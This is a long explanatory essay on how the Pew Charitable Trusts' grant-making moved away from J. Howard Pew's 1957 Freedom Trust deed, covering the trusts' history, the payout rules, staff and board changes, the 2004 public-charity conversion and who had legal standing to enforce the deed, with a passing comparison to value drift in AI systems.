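# How the Pew Charitable Trusts moved away from J. Howard Pew's intent, and what the case says about fixing values in institutions and AI

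## What J. Howard Pew asked for when he set up his trust

The Pew Charitable Trusts is a large American charity based in Philadelphia, best known for the opinion polls of its subsidiary, the Pew Research Center. Its money came from four children of the founder of the Sun Oil Company, who gave it through seven trusts between 1948 and 1979. One of them, J. Howard Pew (1882–1971), ran Sun Oil for 35 years and was a free-market conservative and a devout Presbyterian. In 1957 he created the J. Howard Pew Freedom Trust to teach Americans the value of limited government, free markets and Christian faith. After his death, the people in charge of the seven trusts stopped funding conservative policy groups and began funding environmental regulation and campaign-finance reform. In 2004 they turned the organization into a public charity.

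Conservatives tell the story as a warning to donors. In *Nation's Leading Foundations Violate Donor Intent*, Wooster (2002) asked why anyone would set up a foundation that will back causes he opposes once he and his friends are dead. The story is also an example of value drift, in which the goals that an institution, a person or an AI system acts on move away from its original ones over time. How good an example depends on what Pew asked for and how much of the money his requests covered.

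A charitable trust is a fund for a purpose that the law counts as charitable, such as relieving poverty or promoting education, religion or health. The donor creates it with a deed of trust, which sets out what the money is for. A trustee, which can be a person or a company, legally holds the money and must use it for that purpose. Deeds vary widely in how tightly they bind the trustee, and according to the legal guide *Charitable Trusts*, a donor may even let the trustee choose the purpose. Until 2004 the Pew trusts were private foundations, the American term for charities funded by one or a few donors. Private foundations face strict rules on payout, lobbying and self-dealing. Public charities draw on wider support and face looser rules.

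Donor intent is the purpose for which a donor gave money. The deed is the best evidence of it, but the donor's other statements and past giving are also evidence. In J. Howard Pew's case, the deed, the speeches and the giving are roughly consistent, though they do not all apply to the same money.

### The family and its seven trusts

Joseph Newton Pew, who founded Sun Oil, died in 1912. In February 1948 his four surviving children, J. Howard, Mary Ethel, Joseph Jr. and Mabel Pew Myrin, incorporated the Pew Memorial Foundation in their parents' memory. They endowed it with Sun Oil stock worth about $50 million, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *New Paths to a Better Future* (2018). They gave anonymously, following the biblical advice to give in secret. The first cheque, for $30,000, went to the American Red Cross.

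Four Pews founded the Trusts, though people sometimes say seven did. The mistake may come from the number of trusts, or from the foundation's first board, which had seven members. Fiero's *The Pew Charitable Trusts*, a short history of the organisation, lists the three board members who weren't founders as a cousin, Joseph Jr.'s son, and a man named Hufnagel, who was a nephew of J. Howard's wife.

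The seven trusts came into being over 22 years. The dates below follow The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew 75 Years*.

| Trust | Created or activated | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Memorial Trust | 1957 | Took over the assets of the 1948 foundation |
| Mary Anderson Trust | 1957 | Bears the name of the siblings' mother |
| J. Howard Pew Freedom Trust | 1957 | The one with a known political and religious purpose |
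| J.N. Pew Jr. Charitable Trust | 1963 | Began at Joseph Jr.'s death |
| Knollbrook Trust | 1965 | Bears the name of J. Howard's home |
| Mabel Pew Myrin Trust | 1972 | Drawn up in 1957, began after her death |
| Medical Trust | 1979 | Mary Ethel's legacy |

The four Pew siblings differed in their politics and the causes they supported, so anyone describing what "the Pews" wanted has to specify which Pew. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups and their funders, counts all four as Republicans but only the two brothers as conservatives. Mary Ethel cared about the Red Cross and left her money to medicine. Mabel founded a village where people with developmental disabilities could live and work.

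### What Pew believed and paid for

J. Howard's views are easy to establish because he stated them for decades. The fullest short account is *J. Howard Pew*, a biography from Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of mostly conservative donors. In 1911 the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil, Sun's giant competitor, and the family took this as proof that industry does best when markets are free. Pew later attacked the New Deal, President Roosevelt's 1930s programme of relief and economic regulation, as a "government cartel" worse than any private one. In a 1938 lecture quoted by InfluenceWatch, he said he wanted enterprise free from monopoly, "private or governmental". After the war he campaigned against price controls.

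He gave money in line with these beliefs. He sat on the board of the Foundation for Economic Education, which publishes arguments for free markets, and he supported two young conservative think tanks, the Hoover Institution and the American Enterprise Institute. But he quarrelled with the Foundation for Economic Education because it opposed tariffs. The dispute was small, but it shows that even his allies could not infer his position on a given policy from the words "free market" alone. They had to ask him, which was no longer possible after he died in 1971.

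Pew supported Grove City College in Pennsylvania, where he had studied, for longer than any other cause. He joined its board in 1912, stayed until he died and chaired it for four decades. He said the college's foremost mission would always be to teach students to appreciate their liberty and recognise threats to it. He also gave to dozens of other colleges, several of them historically black.

Pew devoted more of himself to religion after he stepped down as president of Sun Oil in 1947. He thought that liberal ministers were ruining the Protestant churches by preaching social reform, and he fought Presbyterian resolutions supporting collective bargaining and birth control. He paid for much of the launch of *Christianity Today*, an evangelical magazine. Philanthropy Roundtable puts his contribution at $150,000, and InfluenceWatch puts it at $200,000 over two years. He also gave millions to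 the Christian Freedom Foundation, which mailed a newsletter on economics to 180,000 ministers twice a month.

Pew's interest in teaching economics to clergymen followed from his belief that "freedom is indivisible." In a passage that appears in Capital Research Center's *Martin Morse Wooster*, he wrote that if Americans lost any one of their religious, political or industrial freedoms, the rest would fail. In his view, a church that endorsed economic planning was therefore endangering its own freedom.

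### The 1957 deed

The deed of the Freedom Trust puts this creed into legal form. Philanthropy Roundtable prints the longest published extract, which has three paragraphs.

The trust's first purposes concern government. It is to teach Americans about "the evils of bureaucracy" and the need to keep government limited, as the framers of the Constitution and the Bill of Rights intended. It is also to show them what happens when a people trades its freedom for "the false promises of socialism and a planned economy", and to describe the persecution, hardship and death that earlier generations endured to win that freedom.

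The economic paragraph is the most concrete. Pew wanted the public to learn the benefits of free markets, the dangers of inflation, the need for a stable monetary standard, and "the paralyzing effects of government controls" on everyday life. He then returned to the Bill of Rights.

The last of Pew's aims concerned religion. He wanted the trust to promote recognition that Christianity and freedom depend on each other, and to explain the view that faith in God must come before the blessings of liberty, "for God is the author of liberty". He called failing to fight for liberty a crime punished by servitude.

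The extract is clear about doctrine but much less definite about what a trustee should do in practice. Nearly all its verbs are about teaching: acquaint, point out, inform, promote recognition, expound. Pew named no recipients and no type of project. The extract also does not list forbidden uses, which matters for judging later grants. Using the trust's money to campaign for tighter regulation of industry would contradict the paragraph on government controls. A grant to a hospital would not serve the stated purpose, but nothing in the extract rules it out.

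The wording looks reliable. The people who quote it are mostly critics of the Trusts, but InfluenceWatch takes its phrases from a 1985 report on the Freedom Trust that the trustee published, so the trustee was still printing Pew's instruction fourteen years after his death.

The extract has an ellipsis in the middle, and no full text of the deed seems to be publicly available, so we don't know whether Pew also gave the trustee discretion over the purpose or added a general charitable purpose beside the specific one. Either clause would change the case considerably, because grants that seem to breach the three paragraphs might then be allowed by the deed as a whole. It should be possible to find out from the trustee, which is also the trustee of the Pew Memorial Trust. According to a tax return for that trust, reproduced by the filings database Siviq, its governing documents are available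 to anyone who makes a reasonable request.

### How much of the money the instruction covered

Most of the other trusts had nothing like these three paragraphs. InfluenceWatch describes most of their charters as "vague". The site is unreliable on dates (it puts the creation of all seven trusts in the 1940s), but this description weakens its own argument, which is some reason to believe it. Beuttler's *Pew Memorial Trust* calls the largest of the seven a "general-purpose foundation".

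The proportions are therefore important. When Pew died in 1971, nearly all of his remaining $100 million went to the Freedom Trust, and the various other Pew trusts held about $900 million, according to Philanthropy Roundtable. That gives

$$\frac{100}{100 + 900} = 10\%.$$

The detailed instruction covered about a tenth of the money.

This figure is rough and probably a little low, because the $100 million covers only the bequest and leaves out whatever the Freedom Trust, by then 14 years old, held before 1971. As a check, Lucidodata's *J Howard Pew Freedom Trust* gives the trust's assets as $823.5 million in its 2023 filing. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Consolidated Statements of Financial Position* (2025) values the charity's interest in the trusts at $6.14 billion for 2024, which makes the Freedom Trust's share about 13 percent. The Pew Memorial Trust alone held $4.27 billion in 2024, by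 Siviq's figures, or more than two-thirds of the total. The years do not quite match and the valuation methods may differ, but an estimate of between a tenth and a seventh for the Freedom Trust's share seems safe.

This arithmetic covers only the money under a written instruction, and a critic of the Trusts could fairly reply that donor intent is wider than that. J. Howard chaired the committee that chose the grants for all the family's trusts. Beuttler writes that under J. Howard's leadership the trusts supported a range of conservative political and religious causes, including Billy Graham's evangelical crusades. If past giving is evidence of intent, some of his outlook applied to the general money as well.

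I find this reply only partly convincing on the evidence of the grants themselves.

The Memorial Trust's large grants went mostly to projects like hospital wings and college buildings, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *When You Say You Believe in God, What Do You Mean?* (2018). Funding such projects does not commit a trustee to small government. J. Howard also helped draft the family's other trusts. He knew how to write a narrow purpose, as he did for his own trust, so the breadth of the others is unlikely to have been an oversight.

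### Broad charters, endowments and Glenmede

The Pews preferred broad charters with little detail because these left them free to act. Taxes also shaped their planning, which goes back to at least 1932, when wealthy families feared Roosevelt's proposed inheritance taxes, according to *Secularizing Philanthropy in the Twentieth Century* (2018). This breadth had no drawback for the founders while they were alive, because they were the ones using the freedom it gave, but their successors inherited that freedom along with the money.

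Pew himself had doubts about permanent funds. When the Chapel of the Four Chaplains, an interfaith memorial in Philadelphia, asked for a gift to its endowment, he refused. He told its chaplain that endowment destroys an institution's efficacy, just as security destroys an individual's. The family often gave this reason, that an assured income makes an organisation lazy.

The letter may not reflect a principle Pew held. He disliked the chapel's liberal, interfaith religion and may have wanted a polite way to decline. He also told the chaplain that his group never contributed to endowments, which was untrue. In the late 1950s, for instance, the Pew Memorial Trust put $500,000 into a permanent pension fund for Grove City College, after federal and state officials had pressed the college to provide pensions and pay social security tax. The family trusts he helped to build were also endowments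 of the kind he warned the chaplain against, worth tens and later hundreds of millions of dollars. Pew wanted the trustee to keep the stock and give away only the dividends, so that the principal would last.

J. Howard Pew relied on the trustee to protect his intent. By 1956 the foundation had made 181 grants worth $12.5 million, and the work had outgrown a family board. That year the Pews chartered the Glenmede Trust Company, named after the family estate. It started with two employees and became trustee of each Pew trust in turn.

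A special succession agreement governed who could sit on Glenmede's twelve-member board. Fiero writes that the aim was to preserve the founders' vision. Nine of the directors were major Sun Oil stockholders, including the four founders and other members of the 1948 board, and these nine formed the committee that chose the grants. This was the main protection for the founders' wishes over the nine-tenths of the money that had no detailed instruction. It relied on the choice of directors, on the assumption that relatives and fellow stockholders would keep wanting what the founders wanted. Joseph Jr. died in 1963, J. Howard in late 1971 and Mabel a few weeks later, leaving Mary Ethel as the only surviving founder.

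## How the trusts' giving changed after the founders died

J. Howard Pew had chaired the committee that chose the grants and had done more than anyone else to set the Trusts' direction. After his death, the committee replaced him with Robert Dunlop, who had also succeeded him as president of Sun Oil. Dunlop's successor was R. Anderson (Andy) Pew, a great-grandson of the company's founder and a director since 1967. The family had planned this kind of succession, with a trusted Sun executive followed by a Pew. The giving still changed over about twenty years, and some of the earliest changes came from the family.

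### More money to give away

The first pressure came from the tax code, which from 1970 required private foundations to pay out a minimum share of their assets each year. SNAC's *Pew Charitable Trusts*, an entry in a database of archives, puts the minimum at 5 percent. The Pews had preferred to keep their Sun stock and give away its small dividends. In 1948 the foundation's 880,000 shares, worth about $50 million, paid $880,000, a yield of 1.8 percent. If the yield was similar in 1970, dividends could not cover the new minimum. According to Fiero's *The Pew Charitable Trusts*, Glenmede in effect had to sell some stock and reinvest the money at a higher return.

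Grants rose fivefold in eight years and kept rising. The figures below are from Fiero, except the 1987 figure, which is from Detjen's *Changes At Pew Charitable Trusts* (1988).

| Year | Grants ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 9.4 |
| 1975 | 33 |
| 1978 | 49.6 |
| 1987 | 130.4 |
| 1989 | 146 |
| 1993 | 167 |
| 1999 | 250.2 |

The 1978 figure is almost exactly 5 percent of the $1 billion the trusts held around the time of J. Howard's death, so the payout rule alone could explain most of the early increase. Glenmede hired professional staff during the 1970s and set up formal application procedures. New federal filing requirements also ended the family's anonymous giving.

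Some of the new money went to the environment. Pew Charitable Trusts' *In Memoriam Robert Anderson Pew* credits Andy Pew and his cousin J. Howard Pew II with starting this work. Andy said that *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides, had inspired him. He also ran two subsidiaries of Sun, the oil company, and was the last of the family to work there. One of the first grants, in 1974, went to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. Ocean research does not contradict J. Howard Pew's deed, but the grants brought the Trusts into a field where they later campaigned for regulation.

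The Trusts also gave more to conservative think tanks in these years. The Freedom Trust gave the American Enterprise Institute $6 million between 1976 and 1981, according to SourceWatch's *Howard Pew Freedom Trust*. SourceWatch is a wiki, so its figure is weak evidence on its own, but Beuttler also writes that the Trusts began actively supporting such groups in the 1970s and 1980s.

These grants make it hard to accept Philanthropy Roundtable's date for the start of the drift. It says the trustees honoured the Freedom Trust's charter "to the letter" for a few years and then quickly eroded it from 1977, but it names no grant or decision from that year. InfluenceWatch says the drift began in the early 1970s and accelerated in 1986. The two may be dating different changes, since new kinds of grant began in 1974 while the old conservative ones continued well into the 1980s, and the Trusts funded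 both for about a decade.

### From answering requests to starting projects

Until the late 1970s the committee mostly waited for applications and judged them, often on what family members already knew about the applicant. In March 1979, according to Fiero, it decided to start some projects of its own, though the Trusts' timeline, *Pew 75 Years*, dates this to 1978. The committee sorted its grants into seven fields, one of them called American Policy and Values, and hired consultants to advise on them.

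Health was the first area to change. The consultants recommended a health policy programme, which the committee approved in 1981. The programme made four grants worth $9 million the next year. A scheme to support young biomedical researchers then became the model for later projects. The staff would identify an issue, choose an advisory panel, invite proposals, and have an outside agency run the projects they selected.

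This procedure shifted the choice of problem from applicants and the family's acquaintances towards consultants and staff, so it mattered much more who the staff were. The procedure was not inherently left-wing, since the Trusts could have used it to run a programme on the dangers of inflation.

The family's objection to the biomedical programme was about its name, not politics. Joseph N. Pew III, Joseph Jr.'s son and a board member since 1948, disliked putting the Pew name on it because the founders had wanted no recognition for their gifts, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *A History of Progress and Results*. The board approved the programme after Rebecca Rimel, the employee who had proposed it, promised to protect the name.

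### Langfitt, Rimel and the policy campaigns

In September 1983 the Trusts hired Rimel, a nurse who had taught neurosurgery at the University of Virginia, to oversee health projects. She was the first person with specific expertise they had appointed. Thomas Langfitt, a neurosurgeon, became Glenmede's president in 1986, succeeding a man with a background in accounting. Rimel replaced a former oil executive as executive director in 1988 and succeeded Langfitt in 1994. The old management had hired her, so she did not arrive as part of Langfitt's new regime. InfluenceWatch wrongly reports that he brought her in as executive director in 1986.

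InfluenceWatch also reports that Langfitt fired 95 percent of the staff. That may have been a small number of people, since Rimel had only twelve co-workers when she arrived, according to Smart Business' *Public treasure*. The new staff had different interests. The journalist Roger Williams wrote in *Foundation News* that nearly all the grants to right-wing groups had ended by 1991. That year Rimel told *Town and Country* that she hoped to "reinfuse the idealism of the Sixties" into the work.

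In 1990 the Trusts hired Joshua Reichert to run their environmental programme. The early grants had funded science, and Reichert's programme funded advocacy as well. In 1994 the Trusts led the creation of the National Environmental Trust, which lobbied for stricter limits on air pollution. The *Boston Globe* reported in 1997 that the Trusts had helped persuade President Clinton to adopt air rules that the oil industry strenuously opposed. Of everything the Trusts funded, the campaign for these rules is the hardest to reconcile with a deed that warns against "the paralyzing effects of government controls". By Wooster's figures, environmental spending reached $52 million in 2000, equal to about a fifth of the Trusts' total grants in 1999.

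Campaign-finance reform is a less clear case. The Trusts spent about $40 million on it between 1994 and 2004, out of more than $140 million from all donors, according to Philanthropy Roundtable. Most of the work was part of a programme that began in 1996 and paid for research, reform proposals and efforts to win support in both parties. In 2002 Congress passed the McCain–Feingold Act, which banned national candidates from raising unregulated "soft money", and the Trusts then supported the lawyers who defended it in the Supreme Court. Sean Treglia, a former programme officer, later told a conference that the idea had been "to create an impression that a mass movement was afoot" and that he had encouraged grantees never to mention Pew. Rimel replied that Treglia had retracted the charge of concealment.

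Critics see limits on political spending as limits on speech, and J. Howard's deed twice invokes the Bill of Rights. Rimel regarded the law as bipartisan election reform, and a Republican president signed it. The deed does not settle this disagreement. The sum was also modest for the Trusts, at under $4 million a year, about 2 percent of their grants.

### How much of the giving was political

In 1995, Robert Lerner and Althea Nagai made the best-known measurement of this change by classifying the Trusts' grants to political groups as liberal or conservative and totaling each. The conservative Capital Research Center, which also runs InfluenceWatch, commissioned and published their study. They found that conservative groups received $2.4 million in 1981, nothing in 1993 and $150,000 in 1994. Liberal groups received three times as much as conservative ones in 1986 and 40 times as much in 1994.

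The last ratio sounds overwhelming partly because the conservative figure is so small. In millions of dollars, and using the 1993 total because it is the nearest available, the liberal share was

$$\frac{40 \times 0.15}{167} = \frac{6}{167} \approx 4\%.$$

More than 90 percent of the money therefore went to recipients that Lerner and Nagai placed on neither side. The same was probably true in 1981. InfluenceWatch's summary gives no total for that year, but if the total was between those for 1978 and 1987, the conservative share was between 2 and 5 percent. By this count, political groups of any kind received a small part of the budget both before and after the change.

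Four percent is probably too low, though. A single programme on population growth and resource use made 82 grants worth more than $19.4 million between 1993 and 1996, or nearly $5 million a year, according to *Defusing the population 'bomb'*, an article on the conservative commentary site Enter Stage Right. If Lerner and Nagai had counted all of it as liberal, all other liberal grants in 1994 would have totalled only about $1 million, so they must have left out a good deal that J. Howard Pew would have called liberal. InfluenceWatch does not report how they sorted groups. Even if all environmental spending counted as liberal, the liberal share in 2000 would be around a fifth, with most of the rest going to health, education, culture, religion and social services.

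A larger shift was geographic and had little to do with politics. Philadelphia organisations received 56 percent of the grants in 1980 and 23 percent in 1991, according to the *Philadelphia Inquirer*. Mabel Pew Myrin's granddaughter Karen told the paper that the Trusts had not returned her calls when she sought a grant for the village that Mabel had founded. Her complaint was also about a donor's wishes, in this case those of J. Howard's sister, whose politics are rarely discussed.

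Some later grants went to conservative causes or won conservative allies. From 2011 the Trusts worked on public pensions, and in 2017 they supported a Pennsylvania law that moved future state employees into plans with less generous guarantees. An advocate for public pensions complained that Pew's centrist reputation had helped such ideas win support. Between 2011 and 2015 the Trusts gave $4.7 million to the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, for criminal justice work. They had already advised Texas in 2007, when the state was planning eight new prisons but chose to expand alternatives for nonviolent offenders. According to Rimel in Philanthropy Daily, Texas avoided nearly $2 billion in expected costs.

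The Texas foundation received almost $1 million a year, about what the American Enterprise Institute had averaged from the Freedom Trust, though a dollar bought much more in the 1970s. The Texas grants are evidence against the charge that Rimel's Trusts simply served the left. But they did not revive J. Howard's programme, because they paid for one policy on which left and right happened to agree, whereas the Freedom Trust's deed called for teaching a political philosophy.

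### Who changed the Trusts

The usual conservative explanation is that the staff took over. Capital Research Center, in a tribute to Wooster, calls such fortunes "in effect, stolen" by people like Rimel. Foundation staff often hold a milder version of this view. A friend of the editors at Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) called a change of chief executive the leading cause of major programme shifts. The timing fits the end of the conservative grants, which disappeared within a few years of Langfitt's arrival, but not the earlier changes. Two Pews began the environmental grants in the 1970s, the committee itself decided to start projects, and liberal groups were already well ahead of conservative ones in 1986, before Langfitt's new staff could have had much effect.

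The board also kept the power to reject grants. When Langfitt reorganised Glenmede in 1987, the old grants committee became the board of a new division called The Pew Charitable Trusts. Joseph N. Pew III stayed on the board until his death in about 2011, and Andy Pew served for 55 years. In 2024, four of the eleven directors were still named Pew. Henry Ford II left the Ford Foundation's board in 1977, publicly complaining that the foundation hardly recognised the capitalism that had created it. Wooster quotes that complaint in his 2002 article but reports no such protest from a Pew director.

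The heirs did not have to become liberals for the giving to change. They only had to care less than J. Howard did about promoting free markets, and more about oceans, medicine or the family's good name. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A History of Mission Drift* (2007) quotes a passage in which Wooster writes that people who create fortunes tend to be conservative, while heirs and foundation executives tend to be liberal. Andy Pew doesn't fit this pattern well. He counted individual freedom among the "enduring truths" that would still hold in 100,000 years, and thought the founders had seen no conflict between such beliefs and adapting to a changing world.

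Rimel says the giving changed because the world changed. This partly explains the changes in health and environmental giving, where new diseases and new science created work that nobody could have planned in 1957. It explains much less well why the economic education stopped. Inflation, one of the dangers named in the deed, passed 13 percent in 1980, just as the Trusts were redesigning their programmes. The conservative grants were also almost gone before the collapse of the Soviet Union could have made warnings about socialism seem less urgent.

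Other foundations moved the same way, which suggests that fashion played a part. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Protecting Your Legacy* (2022) lists Carnegie, Ford, MacArthur, Pew and Rockefeller as examples of the same pattern. Another article in Philanthropy Daily reports that, of five foundations that gave to the American Enterprise Institute in its early years, two have closed and three, including Pew, have "gone left". The Trusts also had a model to copy. James Piereson, who ran the conservative John M. Olin Foundation, traced it to Ford, which in the late 1960s paid networks of advocacy groups, litigators and researchers to press for policies. In his account, printed in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Foundations and Public Policy*, conservative foundations such as Olin adopted the method a decade later. Since foundations on both sides used it, fashion may explain why the Trusts turned to policy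 campaigns but not which side they chose.

The lists of drifting foundations also come from critics who were looking for examples of drift. The Duke Endowment, whose trustees read the founder's indenture aloud every year, operated in the same era and followed his instructions much more closely.

The dates suggest that the change required both the board and the staff. The board of the 1970s might have kept funding both oceanography and the American Enterprise Institute if left to itself. Langfitt and Rimel ended that arrangement, and directors who had known J. Howard allowed it. The family's safeguard had secured the right kind of director, but it could not ensure that those directors shared his aims.

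### Whether anyone could know what Pew would have wanted

Wooster regarded this as betrayal. He thought the Trusts had ignored a donor who had explained himself at length, and were spending his money on programmes the Pews "would have abhorred". Rimel answered him and similar critics in several ways over the years. In 2000 she said that J. Howard had held strong convictions and that his successors were following his tradition by having strong convictions too. She also said that "we cannot divine" what he would have done in current circumstances. Later she quoted Joseph N. Pew III, who thought that "seventy or 80 percent" of the problems the Trusts worked on had not existed when the donors were alive. He said the founders had left the family to lead the institution as society's needs changed.

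The appeal to strong convictions is a poor argument, because it would justify any use of the money by anyone determined enough. Joseph N. Pew III's testimony deserves more respect than Wooster gave it. In Capital Research Center's *Pew Charitable Trusts CEO Rebecca Rimel Announces Retirement* (2019), Wooster asked why "vague memories of long-dead grandparents" should count for more than J. Howard's own words, but Joseph was J. Howard's nephew and had sat on the family's board with him for more than twenty years. However, Joseph was also defending decisions he had helped to make, and he seems to have disliked asking what the dead would have wanted. Rimel told Piereson's audience that the family often asked what "Aunt Mabel or J. Howard" would have done, and then quoted a donor's son, evidently Joseph, who wanted the board to "stop looking for ghost support for our positions".

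Their reply is a good one for most of the money. About nine-tenths of it came under broad charters, and a donor who writes a broad charter leaves later trustees to decide. *The Pew Family*, the citation for the Pews' Carnegie Medal of Philanthropy, quoted Andrew Carnegie's view that "no wise man will bind Trustees forever" to particular causes. That view fits the Pew Memorial Trust reasonably well.

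The reply mostly fails for the Freedom Trust, because J. Howard did bind its trustees. His deed set out a point of view rather than a list of problems that time might solve or replace, and trustees can apply a point of view to new problems as easily as to old ones. A limit on emissions, for example, is a government control whether or not anyone worried about emissions in 1957. Rimel was right that nobody can know J. Howard's position on every modern policy, but the trustees could have kept teaching the public about free markets and limited government, as he had asked in the deed, without knowing it.

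Because the published figures combine all seven trusts, it is harder to tell whether the trustees broke the deed. Around 2000, the Trusts were granting a little over $200 million a year. A tenth of that was about $20 million, and by Beuttler's figures the religion programme alone gave at least that much. The trustees could therefore have spent the Freedom Trust's whole share on religion and paid for the environmental campaigns from the general trusts. A critic could still object that the programme supported research on religion in public life, which is quite different from teaching that God is the author of liberty. To prove a breach, someone would have to compare the Freedom Trust's own grant lists with the full text of the deed.

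## The 2004 conversion and the limits of legal enforcement

Nobody seems to have asked a court whether the trustees had broken the Freedom Trust's deed. The Trusts went to court in 2003 because they wanted to change from private foundations to a public charity. InfluenceWatch treats this conversion as the point at which J. Howard Pew's instruction lost its legal force, but the Freedom Trust still exists and its money is still restricted. It is harder to explain why the restriction had so little effect.

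### How the trusts became a public charity

Until 2003 "The Pew Charitable Trusts" was only a name for seven trusts that shared a trustee and a staff. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Big Change Afoot at Pew Trusts* (2003) gives the fullest account of the change. The Trusts formed a new corporation under the old name, and in April 2003 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recognised it as a public charity. Two Pennsylvania courts also gave their approval. On January 1, 2004 each of the seven trusts became a supporting organization, a charity that exists to fund a named public charity, in this case the new corporation. Glenmede remained trustee and kept managing the investments, while Glenmede's 130 grant-making staff moved to the new charity.

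The main obstacle was the public-support test, which is meant to ensure that a public charity really has a range of donors. According to Hurst (2003), in *Pew Seeks Flexibility Through New 'Public Charity' Status*, the new charity had to get at least 10 percent of its funding from five or more independent donors. The number five follows from a cap in the tax rules. One donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2 percent of the charity's total, however large they are, so a single giant trust would have scored 2 percent and failed. If each Pew trust supplied at least 2 percent, the seven together scored

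$$7 \times 2\% = 14\%.$$

The IRS treated the seven trusts as separate donors, although four siblings had created them and one trust, the Pew Memorial Trust, held most of the money. Five trusts would have been just enough for the conversion. The Trusts also promised to raise money from other people and to add up to four directors from outside the family.

Few foundations could do the same. Rimel told Hurst that it was "hard to imagine another foundation being dealt the same deck". Experts who spoke to the Chronicle knew of only one sizable precedent, the Rockefeller Family Fund in 1996, which had a group of cousins who qualified as separate donors.

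Sources disagree about the date of the conversion because it took more than a year. A history page by The Pew Charitable Trusts gives 2002, probably because the new corporation was formed that year, as reported in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026). InfluenceWatch uses 2003, the year of the IRS ruling. The new status took effect in 2004.

The table compares the rules before and after the conversion with the charity's position two decades later.

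| | Before 2004 | From 2004 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax on investment income | About $4 million a year | None | None |
| Lobbying | Off limits | Legal, up to about 5 percent of the budget | $1.5 million in fees to outside lobbyists |
| Payout | At least 5 percent of assets | A promise to maintain support | About 5.5 percent |
| Board | Family majority | A promised family minority | Four of 13 directors named Pew |

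The tax saving was small compared with the $200 million or so that the trusts expected to pay the charity each year. The charity's freedom to run its own projects has mattered more. In the year to June 2025, the charity and its subsidiaries spent $229 million on their own programmes and $88 million on grants, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Consolidated Financial Statements and Independent Auditors' Report* (2025). Its gifts still come mostly from the seven trusts. Outside donors gave $45 million that year, about 12 percent of the total.

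### The argument between Eisenberg and Rimel

Pablo Eisenberg, a senior fellow at Georgetown University, made the best-known criticism of the conversion in *Pew's Shift to Charity Status Goes Against What Is Best for the Public* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2003). He called the IRS decision "legal gimmickry", arguing that money from one family is no more public when it comes through seven trusts than through one. He also objected that the charity could now lobby, that no law would make it keep paying out 5 percent, and that the family would still control the board. In his view, the IRS and the state attorney general had allowed the conversion without consulting anyone.

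Rimel replied in *Change in Pew's Structure Is in the Public Interest* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2004). She wrote that the public-support test was the law and that the Trusts had met it. She said the Trusts had told the courts and the attorney general that they would not reduce their support for charitable work. She also wrote that Pew family members would soon be a minority on the board and that the Trusts had not decided to lobby.

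Eisenberg replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Changes at Pew* (2004), conceding that he had been wrong to suggest that two or three trusts might be enough to pass the test, when the minimum was five. But he also made a better argument, that the family could lose its majority of seats and still control the board. Six of the new corporation's nine founding members came from the family, and the founding members would elect the other directors and could remove them.

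Rimel's promise on payout has held so far. The trusts paid the charity $336 million in the year to June 2025, from assets worth $6.14 billion at the start of that year. Good faith may not be the only reason, because the IRS form *Public Charity Status and Public Support* sets a distribution requirement for some kinds of supporting organization, possibly including the Pew trusts. Her denial that the Barnes Foundation, a Philadelphia-area art collection, had any part in the plan is harder to accept. The Trusts were helping to raise $150 million for the Barnes, and the Chronicle's news report had cited a Barnes fund as an example of the outside fundraising that helped Pew qualify.

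Neither writer mentioned J. Howard Pew's wishes. Eisenberg wanted the public to have more say and the family less. The founders had relied on the family to protect their intentions, so a critic worried about donor intent might have wanted the family to keep its majority.

### What happened to the Freedom Trust

The charity's audited accounts show that all seven trusts still exist, including the Freedom Trust, with Glenmede as trustee and the charity as sole beneficiary. Charity Navigator's directory entry, *J Howard Pew Freedom Tr*, lists the Freedom Trust as a separate organisation with its own tax number. InfluenceWatch states that the conversion "formally abolished" the Freedom Trust and removed every restriction in it, but it cites no document for this claim, and the audited accounts show that the claim is wrong.

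The accounts also describe two of the trusts as restricted in purpose. The Medical Trust's money must go to medicine, and the Freedom Trust's to "purposes related to freedom, the American form of government, and religious faith". Together they paid the charity $59.4 million in the year to June 2025. The Freedom Trust holds about 13 percent of all the trusts' assets, so if each trust pays out at the same rate, it paid about $45 million of that.

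This restriction is much looser than the published part of the deed, and it omits J. Howard Pew's economic aims. The accounts' wording would cover a course on the dangers of central planning, but it would also cover a poll on trust in Congress or a grant to improve how elections are run. The charity reports that it spent all of the Freedom Trust's money but does not list the programmes that used it.

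The accountants may have shortened the deed's wording, its unpublished part may be broader, or one of the courts may have loosened the purpose in 2003. The decrees would probably settle this, but they do not appear to be available online, and the press coverage does not name the courts. Some of the trust's terms must have changed, because the grants committee used to choose among many recipients and all the money now goes to one. But a restriction survives, which is good evidence that the courts did not remove the purpose entirely.

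The conversion also came too late to explain the change in the grants, because most of that change had happened by 2000. Rimel told the Chronicle in 2003 that the Trusts already did "a whole lot of advocacy work" and had never felt a need to hold back. She said the Trusts would support the same causes after the conversion.

The 2004 conversion made the change harder to reverse. Before then, a new grants committee that shared J. Howard's views could have sent the Freedom Trust's income directly to the American Enterprise Institute. Glenmede must now pay that income to the charity, so anyone who wanted to revive the old programme would have to win over the charity's board or persuade a court to change the trust again.

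### Who could have enforced the deed

A charitable trust can last forever, and its purpose is legally binding for as long as it does, but very few people have standing, the right to bring a case. *Charitable Trusts and Organizations and the Role of Pennsylvania's Attorney General* (2018), a legal outline, cites the standard American rule that the attorney general, the donor, another trustee, or someone with a special interest in the trust can sue.

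J. Howard Pew was dead, and Glenmede had no reason to sue itself. Under Pennsylvania law, a charity named in the deed as a recipient has rights of its own, but the published part of the deed names none. If Pew had named Grove City College, for example, the college might have been able to object when the trustees changed course. His relatives had no such right merely by being relatives. *The Legal Framework for Restricted Gifts* (Brody 2004), a law professor's survey of the field, lists heirs among the people this rule most often frustrates.

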